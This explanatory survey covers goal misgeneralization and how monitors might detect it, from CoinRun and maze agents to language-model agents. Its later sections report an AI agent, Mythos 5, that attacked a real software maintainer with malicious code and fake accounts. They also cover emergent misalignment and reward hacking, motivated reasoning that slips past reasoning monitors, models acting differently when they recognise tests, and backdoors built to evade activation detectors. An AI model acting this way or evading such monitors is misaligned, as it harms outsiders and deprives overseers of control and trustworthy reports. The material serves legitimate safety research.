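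Jang and colleagues tested a different comparison that needs no list of goals. Before the robot moves, their program computes the robot's first plan twice, once with the real instruction and once with an empty one. If the plans are nearly identical, the instruction isn't affecting the behavior, and the program holds the arm still. For five of the six models, this held the robot still on inputs that specified no task. A similar check in CoinRun could erase the coin from the agent's image and compare the agent's action probabilities before and after. If the probabilities stayed the same even when the agent was beside a coin, the coin would have no influence on the agent. This check would require a program that can find the coin, so the designer would already have to suspect that the agent might ignore it.

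## Can situations where the goals conflict be listed in advance?

Monitoring works much better when designers know which situation to look for. In the earlier CoinRun calculation, checking the coin's position revealed the change in two or three episodes, while a noisy novelty score took about 600. Designers can list some, but not all, of the conflicts in advance by searching a space of possible levels, or by training models that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. When they find a conflict before deployment, they can often train the agent on it as well as monitor for it.

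### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by whether pursuing a proxy goal can reduce the agent's true reward. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true reward by more than C. In their maze, a mouse that reaches the cheese in d steps earns 0.999^(d−1). If the cheese is ten steps away, the best return is 0.991. A mouse that pursues the proxy goal by going to the corner and staying there earns nothing, so the maze is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.991.

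The proxy-distinguishing shift raises the share of C-distinguishing levels from α in training to β in deployment. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which tries to maximize the average return V over the training levels. An agent with the wrong goal can pass such training when α ≤ ε, and the theorem adds what this can cost in deployment:

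If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that comes within ε of the best V in training and is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment, but its true return in deployment is more than βC below the best possible.

With α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, such a policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows only that this policy exists. Whether training produces it depends on what the network learns most easily. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to often learn a proxy instead of the intended goal, because the proxy may rely on simpler features or give reward more often.

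The other theorem concerns training against an adversary that chooses the levels. The adversary looks for the mixture of levels Λ on which the agent's average regret G (its shortfall from the best possible return) is largest, and the agent tries to make that worst case small:

If the maximum of G(π; Λ) over Λ is within ε of its minimum over policies, policy π comes within ε of the best true return in deployment.

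A policy that can see the whole level could act optimally in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. The same bound applies to rare levels, because the adversary can choose them arbitrarily often. If the agent can't see everything that matters, no policy can avoid all regret and the guarantee weakens.

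The adversary has to look for high regret, not just low reward. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimized the agent's return, about 80% of the mazes it stored had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. Agents trained this way did badly even in ordinary mazes. An impossible maze has low reward but zero regret, so an adversary that looks for high regret doesn't select it.

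The designers don't have to name the proxy goal in advance for this to work. They must, however, be able to train the agent on levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal once the search finds them, and the reward must be correct on those levels. The guarantee also covers only levels that the adversary can choose, so if the level generator can't move the coin, the search will miss the levels where the coin's position matters.

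### How well the search works

The experiments compared random sampling of levels with two kinds of adversary. One kept a store of 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and had the agent replay them. The other also made small random edits to the stored levels, so it could turn one such maze into many similar ones. In the main experiments these edits never moved the cheese into or out of the corner, so they could produce a level where the goals conflict only from one where they already did.

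In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, while random sampling needed about 10%. The editing adversary, when given the exact best return for each level, did well in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Longer training did not make up for random sampling's disadvantage in the cheese-on-a-dish maze, where at the lowest shares it did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

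The regret-based methods fell short in several ways:

- **Poor estimates.** In keys and chests, the unreliable estimates of the best return mentioned earlier left the editing adversary doing worse than random sampling.
- **Blind spots.** The experimenters tested trained agents on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Some agents that usually found it still failed at particular positions.
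- **No conflicts to find.** With α = 0, the methods in the main experiments had nothing to amplify. An adversary whose edits could move the cheese anywhere prevented the failure even then, but only because the experimenters had let it move the cheese.

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly improved the learned goal without any adversary, and moving it in more levels helped further. An agent that ignores the coin sometimes hits it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. The agents trained with no moved coins missed the coin slightly less often than this baseline, so they may not have ignored it completely.

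These experiments don't show how a designer could predict the share of conflicts needed for a new task. The cheese-on-a-dish result also depends on a choice that favored the wrong goal. The experimenters repeated the dish's position in six layers of the agent's input to make the failure clearer.

A regret-seeking adversary could also help build a monitor, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues didn't use theirs for this. The levels it stores are ones where some version of the agent went wrong, so a classifier could be trained to tell them from ordinary levels. Unlike a general novelty detector, this classifier would have labeled examples to learn from and would be trained to detect conflicts specifically.

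### Two policies that part at the coin

Another way to recognize a conflict is to keep a policy for each goal and compare what they do in new situations, which can reveal where the choice of goal matters. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that the two policies may behave identically in training.

Suppose the designers of CoinRun have one policy that goes to the coin and another that goes right. At each step x, a monitor calculates

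D(x) = ½ Σ_a |π_coin(a | x) − π_right(a | x)|,

where π(a | x) is the probability that a policy takes action a. The score is 0 if the policies choose identically and 1 if they never choose the same action. On flat ground in an ordinary level, one policy might run with probability 0.95 and jump with probability 0.05, and the other 0.93 and 0.07, so D = 0.02. Below a ledge with a coin on it, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.10 for the policy that goes right, and 0.15 and 0.85 for the one that goes to the coin. Then D = 0.75, and the alarm goes off before the agent has passed the coin.

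If the moved coin lies directly in the agent's path, both policies run into it and the monitor correctly raises no alarm. This case is common. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found in *CoinRun* that a program that only moved right and jumped at random collected 55.5% of randomly placed coins. A perfect detector of moved coins would raise an alarm in every one of these levels, although more than half need no intervention.

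Comparing the two policies can also raise false alarms. Two policies with the same goal may jump over a pit at slightly different moments, which makes D high for a step or two. Designers could instead count lost progress, meaning how many steps farther the agent is from the coin than if it had followed the coin policy. A late jump loses a step or two. Running past the coin loses about two steps for every step taken, because the agent fails to gain one step and must later retrace another, so an alarm set at ten lost steps would go off about five steps after the two paths separate. Unfamiliar scenery is a harder problem, because two policies that both handle it badly will also disagree. The danger would then be real, but it would come from the unfamiliar scenery rather than from conflicting goals.

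### How to train a rival

An ordinary ensemble won't supply these two policies, because networks trained in the same way tend to learn the same shortcut. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, force the difference. They train one network with several output layers, or heads, on labeled data and on unlabeled data from the new conditions. In outline, training minimizes

Σ_i (error of head i on the labeled data) + λ Σ_{i≠j} I(head i; head j),

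where I is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabeled data. It is zero when one head's answer gives no information about the other's. Simply rewarding disagreement would be worse, because a head could then copy another head's rule and reverse every answer on the new data. A further term stops a head from giving the same answer to everything.

Lee and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs described earlier. Every waterbird in the training set was on water and every landbird was on land, but the unlabeled photographs included the other combinations. After training, the researchers obtained the true labels of a few photographs on which the two heads disagreed most, and kept the head that did better on them. That head was right 82.4% of the time on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. The same figure for an ordinary ensemble was 34.8%, and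 choosing its better member in the same way raised this only to 36.0%, so the improvement came from training the heads to differ. The researchers used disagreement to choose which photographs to label, but a monitor could use the same score to trigger an alarm.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, built an alarm of this kind, the Detectron. It works on small batches of new inputs:

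1. Train a new classifier to give the right answers on the training data and to disagree with the deployed classifier on the new batch.
2. Remove the inputs on which it managed to disagree, and repeat with up to four more classifiers.
3. Record the share of the batch on which any of them disagreed.
4. Do the same for many batches of ordinary data, and raise an alarm if the new share exceeds 95% of the ordinary ones.

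For a batch of n inputs, each disagreement has a weight of 1/(n + 1). With ten inputs, disagreeing on all of them counts for 10/11, less than getting one more training example right, so the rivals have to keep fitting the training data. The test needs ordinary batches for comparison because a network trained for long enough learns to disagree on anything. It measures whether disagreement comes more easily on the new data.

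The Detectron takes a lot of compute because every batch requires new training. In *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) propose D3M, a successor that takes less compute because it needs no retraining. It also needs no access to the training data. D3M's network learns a probability distribution over its final scores, and the monitor samples many alternative sets of answers from that distribution. The alarm depends on the highest rate at which any of these sets disagrees with the network's main answers.

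The table gives the share of shifted batches that each method detected. The photographs came from a newer version of an image collection, and the tissue slides and heart patients came from different hospitals. All three shifts lower accuracy.

| Data | Batch size | Ordinary ensemble | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10 | 23% | 37% | 40% |
| Photographs | 50 | 74% | 83% | 74% |
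| Tissue slides | 10 | 10% | 97% | 89% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 13% | 96% | 99% |
| Heart patients | 10 | 2% | 24% | 38% |
| Heart patients | 50 | 32% | 82% | 69% |

The comparison gives D3M an advantage because Nguyen and colleagues allowed it false alarms on up to 10% of ordinary batches, while the Detectron and the ensemble were limited to 5%. D3M's results on the heart patients also varied widely from run to run.

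High detection rates on harmful shifts don't show that a monitor ignores harmless ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with hospital records. A model trained on data from before 2018 predicted deaths about as well in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then included older patients in the data it received, its accuracy fell and D3M detected the change. Ginsberg and colleagues report a less reassuring result. The Detectron quickly raised an alarm when a model trained on photographs of light-skinned celebrities received photographs of other people. They warn that the method is highly sensitive to whatever distinguishes two sets of data. A flexible enough rival model could learn to disagree on any visibly changed input, which would turn the test back into a novelty detector.

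None of these three experiments involved an agent. The difference between the two monitors could matter for the CoinRun agent. The Detectron's rivals train on the input itself, so they could learn to use a coin that the agent ignores. D3M's samples share the network's features and differ only in the last layer, so if those features omit the coin, no sample will implement "go to the coin".

### Who supplies the right rival?

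The main objection to these methods is that something must first produce the right alternative goal. Countless rules fit the CoinRun training levels, including "go to the coin", "go right", "go to the end wall" and "go right unless there is a coin in the middle, then stand still". If the two policies being compared agree on everything the designers care about, or conflict only over something irrelevant, the designers can conclude nothing from the absence of an alarm.

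Raising an alarm takes less information than correcting the agent. The Detectron can raise one if any rival rule, even the one about standing still, fits the training data and easily departs from the agent's behavior on the new levels. This shows that training didn't determine the agent's behavior on those levels, but someone has to know the intended goal to tell whether the agent is wrong.

Both Lee's method and the Detectron also need suitable unlabeled data from the new conditions. If two rules each answer yes half the time and agree on 50% of the unlabeled examples, as independent rules would, their mutual information is zero and Lee's method can settle on that pair. If conflicts are rare and the rules agree on 90%, their mutual information is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1, so training pushes the heads away from the pair the designers want. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization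 via Diversification* (2023) confirms in experiments that such methods depend on how often the misleading cue still holds in the unlabeled data. The methods were also highly sensitive to the choice of network and earlier training, and the best choice for one dataset couldn't be expected to work well on another.

Armstrong and colleagues came closest to solving the problem for CoinRun. Their algorithm, ACE, used images from 50 levels with moved coins, and no reward information, to produce two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. This is encouraging, but the algorithm is proprietary, several of the researchers' results rest on a single pair of candidates, and all 50 levels came from the changed game. In a real deployment, only a handful of episodes among thousands might contain a conflict.

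Designers can also ask a language model for rival goals before any new data exist. Nait El Barj and Sautory gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the maze task and recordings of the mouse, and asked how the training setup could make it generalize badly. In 80% of queries, the answer pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable. The researchers had asked specifically about this kind of failure, and the maze was already a published example. They set aside the other flaws GPT-4 Turbo suggested, so the experiment doesn't show how many suggestions a designer would have to check for each real conflict.

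Designers could also list conflicts by predicting the agent's choices and noting every pair of objects for which the predicted choice differs from the one they want. Brown and Young predict an agent's choices in unseen situations from its training history. With this approach, designers wouldn't have to search for a rival policy, but they would need many comparable agents from which to learn the forecast.

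### Using a conflict to retrain the agent

If designers can find a conflict, they can use it to train the agent further as well as to trigger an alarm. The 2% result in CoinRun shows how little extra training may be needed. Armstrong and colleagues needed no new rewards from the game. A person looked at two images, one for each candidate goal, and picked the one with the coin. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the chosen reward function and collected 71.7% of randomly placed coins, up from 59.1%. Without the person's choice, an agent that pursued the average of both candidates collected 65.4%.

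When designers know of a conflict and can retrain the agent on it, retraining is usually better than monitoring. It removes the cause of the failure, while an alarm leaves the agent with the wrong goal and requires someone to respond every time. But retraining needs a simulator or a safe place to practice, and a reward that is right in the new situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases. A monitor only has to detect the conflict and hand the decision to a person. It is also the more cautious choice when the designers haven't decided what the agent should do, as with the yellow gem and the red line.

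A monitor is still useful after retraining, because the agent can still fail in some situations. To find them, designers can place the cheese in each open square of the maze, record where the mouse fails, and set the monitor to raise an alarm when the cheese is in one of those squares. Testing every open square in one maze took 122 levels. Objects in a kitchen can be arranged in far more ways, so designers of a kitchen robot would have to choose which arrangements to test.

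## Does the evidence carry over to language-model agents?

Most of the evidence comes from settings where researchers knew the training levels, the reward and how a test could differ from training. People who monitor language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing text and using software tools, often know none of these. Separating harmful novelty from harmless novelty is even harder with such agents, and the detection rates from games and mazes don't carry over to them.

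### Familiar compared with what?

The obvious reference data for a game-playing agent are its training levels. Many developers don't disclose the text their language models were trained on, so an outside operator of those models has no equivalent. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, assume an operator who knows nothing about the model's training and has only a "trusted set", a small collection of cases on which the model works normally. A monitor built on a trusted set doesn't measure how far an input is from the training data. A request in Welsh may be unlike anything in the trusted set even though the model was trained on Welsh text, just as some tasks were new to the robot monitors but not to the robot.

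Long tasks make this worse because they have many parts. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* lists open-endedness among the features that set agents apart from older systems, since agents meet situations their designers did not anticipate. Suppose a task involves 100 documents, commands and error messages, and each has a 1% chance of being unlike anything in the reference data. Then 63% of ordinary tasks (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) contain at least one unfamiliar item. A detector that flags a task for a single unfamiliar item would flag most of the agent's good work.

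Developers also train language models in stages, first on general text and then on narrower material (fine-tuning). Almost every later request is new compared with the fine-tuning data, but hardly any is new compared with the text from all stages combined. It isn't obvious which of the two a monitor should use as its reference, because both stages shape what the model does.

### The same behavior from two causes

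In CoinRun, researchers could distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification by checking the agent's score on its training reward. Outsiders can't apply this test to a language model if they don't know what the developers rewarded.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* gives an example of goal misgeneralization in which an agent sends spam to get as many email responses as possible. The example fits the definition if the developers rewarded useful correspondence and useful messages happened to get the most replies in training. If they rewarded the number of replies, the fault lies in the reward. The spam looks the same in both cases. Detecting it with a monitor doesn't require knowing the cause, but researchers need to know the cause to use the case as evidence about goal misgeneralization.

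### Misbehavior that spreads beyond its training

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a language model misbehave on subjects far from that task, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code might also give malicious medical advice. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including methods that change the model very little, but its cause remains contested.

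Emergent misalignment has the structure of goal misgeneralization. The narrow training data fit at least two aims, "do harm in this subject" and "do harm in general", and the model acts on the broader one when the subject changes. But goal misgeneralization also requires the model to remain competent, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that the usual misalignment score does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Changing the judge or threshold also shifts the score substantially, even for the same answers. The paper therefore measures eight kinds of misaligned behavior separately, reports capability and coherence alongside them, and pairs each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. A case counts as goal misgeneralization only if this kind of comparison shows that the model is still capable.

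An input monitor has little chance of detecting this failure, because the fine-tuning changes the model but may not change its inputs. If the same users ask the same questions before and after, the KL divergence between the two input distributions is zero. The failure may still be predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded a model's activations on test questions before any narrow fine-tuning and used them to predict how well aligned its answers to individual questions would be afterward. Developers might use such a forecast to decide which questions to watch, much as Brown and Young's forecasts could pick out pairs of objects in a maze.

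Reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its developers score it, can have a similar effect. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment on separate tests clearly rose when models began hacking during training, while runs without hacking showed no such rise. Models trained with prompts that presented the hacks as acceptable scored about as well on these tests as models that had never learned to hack.

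The hacking is a case of reward misspecification, because the flawed reward reinforced it, but the misbehavior on other tests is closer to goal misgeneralization, because the reward did not require it. Models that had learned to hack generalized differently depending on how the instructions described the hacks, which supports this reading.

The same paper also describes an attempt to get this benefit by training a model on synthetic documents which stated that reward hacking is compatible with good behavior. The model then expressed this belief much more often, even under adversarial questioning, but the belief did not prevent the misalignment. A model's answers about what it should do can therefore be a poor guide to its behavior.

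Attempts to repair a model can also make it harder to monitor. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so the model misbehaves only when some cue is present. Reference data collected without the cue would then look normal. An input monitor could detect an unusual cue, but not an everyday phrase.

### An attack on a real software project

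The most detailed evidence about an agent in realistic conditions comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests new models. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the goal was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI deliberately left internet access on and ran the model without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI says that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts actions outside the intended scope in nine of the 43 runs.

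During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. It may have done so because it lacked evidence that they were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the run from just before the model submitted its code.

When an agent's record of its work becomes too long, the model writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers replaced misleading words such as "persona" in the summary, then added up to 16 clarifications that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the internet connection was real. From each edited summary, they let the model resume the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its commands, and separately asked it about the maintainer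 and the scope of the exercise. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued preparing or carrying out the attack in all 25 runs. The true rate could be lower than 100%, but a rate below about 89% is unlikely given these runs.

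An explicit ban worked much better than information implying that the attack was wrong, which had no visible effect. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued the attack in only three of 25 runs, which is still a worrying number.

Other models also attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. Six of the seven models in the main comparison did this, though only Mythos 5 and two others showed a clear gap when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked, but its reasoning more often mentioned that it might be in an alignment test.

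Järviniemi and colleagues did not know enough about the training to determine whether the attack was goal misgeneralization. If Mythos 5 had practiced only on simulated targets, "complete the exercise" and "complete the exercise without harming outsiders" would have earned the same reward. Encountering a real maintainer would then be a distinguishing situation, and the attack would fit the definition of goal misgeneralization. If the training had instead rewarded attacks that broke the rules, the cause would be reward misspecification. The researchers suspect that training favored reasoning that helps to complete tasks, even when the evidence doesn't support that reasoning, but they call their evidence for this relatively indirect.

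### What could a monitor have detected?

In UK AISI's experiment, the model failed to act on the clarifications. These were plain text, so a program that searched for signs of a real outsider could have found them. The experiment did not test a monitor, and it doesn't show that input monitoring would fail.

The experiment is evidence against using the amount of change in the input as a measure of danger. A novelty score would rise as the summary became less like the original, but the attack rate was the same with 16 clarifications as with none. An alarm would have to depend on what the input implied about the target, so its designers would have to anticipate this particular conflict.

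In the original incident, no text stated outright that the maintainer was a stranger, so a monitor would have had to infer it. Asking the agent would have been unreliable, because Mythos 5 usually judged the matter correctly only after several clarifications. Its answers also got worse during the task. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked the model about the maintainer after every turn, and it said increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated, though the evidence did not support this.

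This is a form of drift, but not goal misgeneralization by itself. The model's weights stayed fixed during the run, so it learned no new goal in training. Its answer to a factual question changed. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* likewise lists value drift over extended operation separately from goal misgeneralization. Drift is still a problem for a monitor because an agent's summaries become its later inputs. In the original run, the summary described real people as simulated, so a monitor that relied on it would have treated the agent's error as fact.

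A second model might have judged the situation better. Most of the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested consistently answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, even where Mythos 5 did not. Using a different model as the judge reduces but does not eliminate the risk that a monitor will share the agent's mistake. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, every model they tested sometimes gave invalid reasons for thinking otherwise. Mythos 5's most common reason, given in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was not evidence that the maintainer was simulated.

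All the clearly invalid reasons favored the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", and it weakens monitors that read a model's written reasoning. According to their report, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in a similar incident, because the reasoning presented the actions as legitimate. Often there was no relevant reasoning to read, since only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

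The agents' effect on the outside world exposed the July incident. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. A monitor of outgoing traffic can detect such transfers without information about what the agent was trying to do or why.

A broader check can take a lot of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of past transcripts for cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. This ruled out 98% of them but still left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. The first scan worked somewhat like an input monitor, since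 it looked for situations in which harm was possible, but Anthropic chose the signs after it knew what kind of incident to look for.

Even the reference runs for a language-model agent may be misleading. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. But newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognize that the exercise was a test of alignment, so the researchers couldn't attribute the decline to better alignment. If a model behaves differently when its reasoning identifies a test, its behavior in tests is a poor reference for deployment.

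### Looking for unusual processing

Inputs and written reasoning can both mislead, so some researchers look for unusual activity inside the model. Mechanistic anomaly detection fits a detector to a model's internal activations on trusted cases, then flags new cases where the model seems to work differently. It doesn't require examples of the bad behavior or an understanding of what the activations mean.

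To test the idea, researchers need a model known to work in two ways. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. The models learned to answer correctly when a question came with the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it came with the name Bob. In the addition task, the models had to judge whether a sum was right. Under Bob's rule, a result counted as correct only if its first digit was one too high, so the accepted answer to 21 + 34 was 65 instead of 55.

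The detector was trained only on easy questions with Alice's name, since people can check the answers to those. At each layer, a small classifier estimated from the activations whether the answer was "true". The detector combined these estimates into one list and computed the list's Mahalanobis distance from the trusted cases. On hard questions, it separated Bob's cases from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

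That result has an obvious weakness. Every trusted case contained the name Alice and every faulty case contained the name Bob, so the detector could succeed by flagging any name other than Alice. It would then be detecting novel names, whether or not the model was reasoning badly.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, dealt with this by using 16 "Alice-like" names for the correct rule and 16 "Bob-like" names for the faulty one. The trusted cases used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob-like names. Every name in the test was therefore new to the detector, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated the faulty rule. In a comparison on Mistral 7B, detection with varied names was better on only one task and much worse on many. This suggests that the earlier detector had relied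 partly on the name.

The table gives the AUROC for two models with the varied names. "Average" covers all the detectors the researchers tried, and "best" is the highest score among them. The best score overstates the performance an operator could expect, because the operator wouldn't know in advance which detector to choose.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best |
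|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| City populations | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Science questions | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

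The best detectors were near perfect on arithmetic, but detection was near chance for Llama on the other tasks. Llama's scores were low on the last three tasks because it never properly learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name, which left little faulty reasoning to detect. It did learn to do so for populations and sentiment, but the detectors still did badly.

The population task also contained a large harmless shift. By accident, "true" was the correct answer to all of Alice's easy questions in training and to none of her hard ones in the test, so ordinary test cases could look very different from the trusted cases. This can't fully explain Llama's score, because the detectors did well on the same task with Mistral.

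Across all tasks, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.74 with Llama. If the values it assigns to normal and faulty cases follow normal distributions with the same spread, it would catch about 23% of faulty cases when it flags 5% of normal ones. A detector that scored 0.95, as in the original experiment, would catch about 75% under the same conditions.

Trying many kinds of detector didn't help much. Those that used activations nearly always did well or badly on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 between their scores. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer were somewhat more independent, but a simple combination of the two kinds did no better.

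### The name or the reasoning?

Varying the names removes the simplest shortcut but not all of them. The model must still distinguish Alice-like names from Bob-like names to choose a rule, so a detector could respond to that distinction rather than to the faulty calculation that follows.

One result suggests that the best detector was responding to something other than faulty reasoning. Mistral failed to learn the faulty rule for modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock, so it was not using the faulty reasoning. The detector still separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.999.

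Johnston and colleagues also compared questions on which the two rules agree with questions on which they disagree. Alice and Bob both reject 57 as the answer to 21 + 34, for example, but they disagree about 55 and 65. Detectors usually did slightly worse where the rules disagree, with a lower AUROC in 19 of the 22 reported combinations of model and detector. The Mahalanobis detector scored 0.71 where the rules disagree and 0.75 where they agree with Llama, and 0.79 and 0.83 with Mistral. A detector that responded mainly to wrong answers should have done better where the rules disagree.

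The detectors may have found a real difference in processing, since a model that follows Bob's rule calculates differently even when it reaches Alice's answer. That would be ideal, because a monitor could then flag an agent that was following the wrong rule before the rule caused an error. Or the detectors may have responded to the type of name, which is the same whether or not the two rules give the same answer. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would swap the names and rules after training the detector, or use a model that switches rules with no cue in the text.

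### Newer detectors and larger models

Keenan and colleagues use a different signal, which they describe as functional attribution. Their program makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects its loss, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a given output. If two cases depend on the same internal machinery, their losses should rise and fall together. An image classifier that recognizes airplanes by their wings will get worse at all ordinary airplanes when a change damages its wing detector. If a hidden marker in the corner of an image makes the classifier answer "airplane", damage to the wing detector will hardly matter. The score for a new input x, with the model's own output ŷ, is

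score = average over trusted cases z of Corr( loss(z), loss(x, ŷ) ),

where Corr is the correlation across the random changes. A low score means that none of the trusted machinery explains the output well, and so triggers the alarm.

The researchers tested this on language models with backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a model misbehave when a trigger appears. Each model responded to its trigger with a fixed hostile sentence. The table gives the AUROC at the end of fine-tuning for the new method and for a Mahalanobis detector on activations.

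| Model and trigger | Mahalanobis | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a fixed tag in the prompt | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed tag in the prompt | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a biography of a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B, trained to hide the trigger from activation detectors | 0.66 | 1.00 |

The third row is the most relevant to the dispute over names, because the model has to infer the triggering fact from a biography instead of spotting a fixed word. The new method worked where the Mahalanobis detector performed close to chance. But it takes far more computation, so Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that needs little computation, then using theirs to check what it flags.

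These experiments all used models smaller than the leading ones. Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights, and the largest model in Mallen's experiments had 12 billion. Keenan and colleagues list the effect of size as an open question. Johnston and colleagues found detection harder in Llama than in the less capable Mistral, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

### When the wrong goal is the normal one

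Quirky and backdoored models differ from agents with misgeneralized goals in a way that matters more than size. Researchers deliberately trained the quirky and backdoored models to follow two rules, and the trusted cases used only one of them. The original CoinRun agent had no second rule to switch to. It was already pursuing the wrong goal in the trusted cases, so its processing on levels with a moved coin could closely match its processing in those cases.

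Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that an operator must trust the mechanisms behind the trusted cases as well as the outputs. Good behavior in training can't establish that the mechanisms are trustworthy if two goals produce the same behavior. Their theory also assumes that a hidden mechanism depends on weights that can change without affecting ordinary performance. In CoinRun, however, the weights that make the agent go right are the ones that earn its reward. Changing them would disturb its behavior both on ordinary levels and on levels with a moved coin, so the losses would stay correlated and the score would look normal. No one has run this test on such an agent, so this is a prediction from the method's design.

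Monitors are more likely to work on a model that has learned more than one way of behaving. A model whose misalignment appears only with a trigger resembles a backdoored model, and a detector with trusted cases from before the trigger might detect the change in behavior. Mythos 5 could be an intermediate case. Its answers to direct questions often conflicted with its actions during the task, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalized differently to the two situations. A detector that used the direct answers as trusted cases might flag the attack, but it might also flag every long task, because working on a long task differs from answering a question in many ways. Testing whether the detector was responding to the attack or just to the long task would require trusted records of long hacking exercises in which the model met a real outsider and left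 that person alone.

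## Can the alarm come before the harm?

An alarm prevents harm only if it comes early enough for someone to stop the agent's action. A monitor that needs several episodes of evidence usually raises the alarm too late to stop the first failure, though it can limit how often the agent repeats it. A monitor that judges single inputs can stop the first failure, but it usually raises more false alarms.

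### The time available

Five events matter:

1. A distinguishing situation arises.
2. The agent commits to an action that nobody can then stop or undo.
3. Harm occurs.
4. The monitor raises an alarm.
5. Someone or something responds.

To prevent the harm, the alarm and the response must both come before the agent commits, which can be well before the harm itself. An agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong person commits when it sends the message, even if the recipient doesn't open it for a week. In the robot tests by Haider and colleagues, stopping the arm could have prevented fewer than half of the drops with the moving box. The requirement is therefore

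time to detect + time to respond < time from the start of the situation to the commitment.

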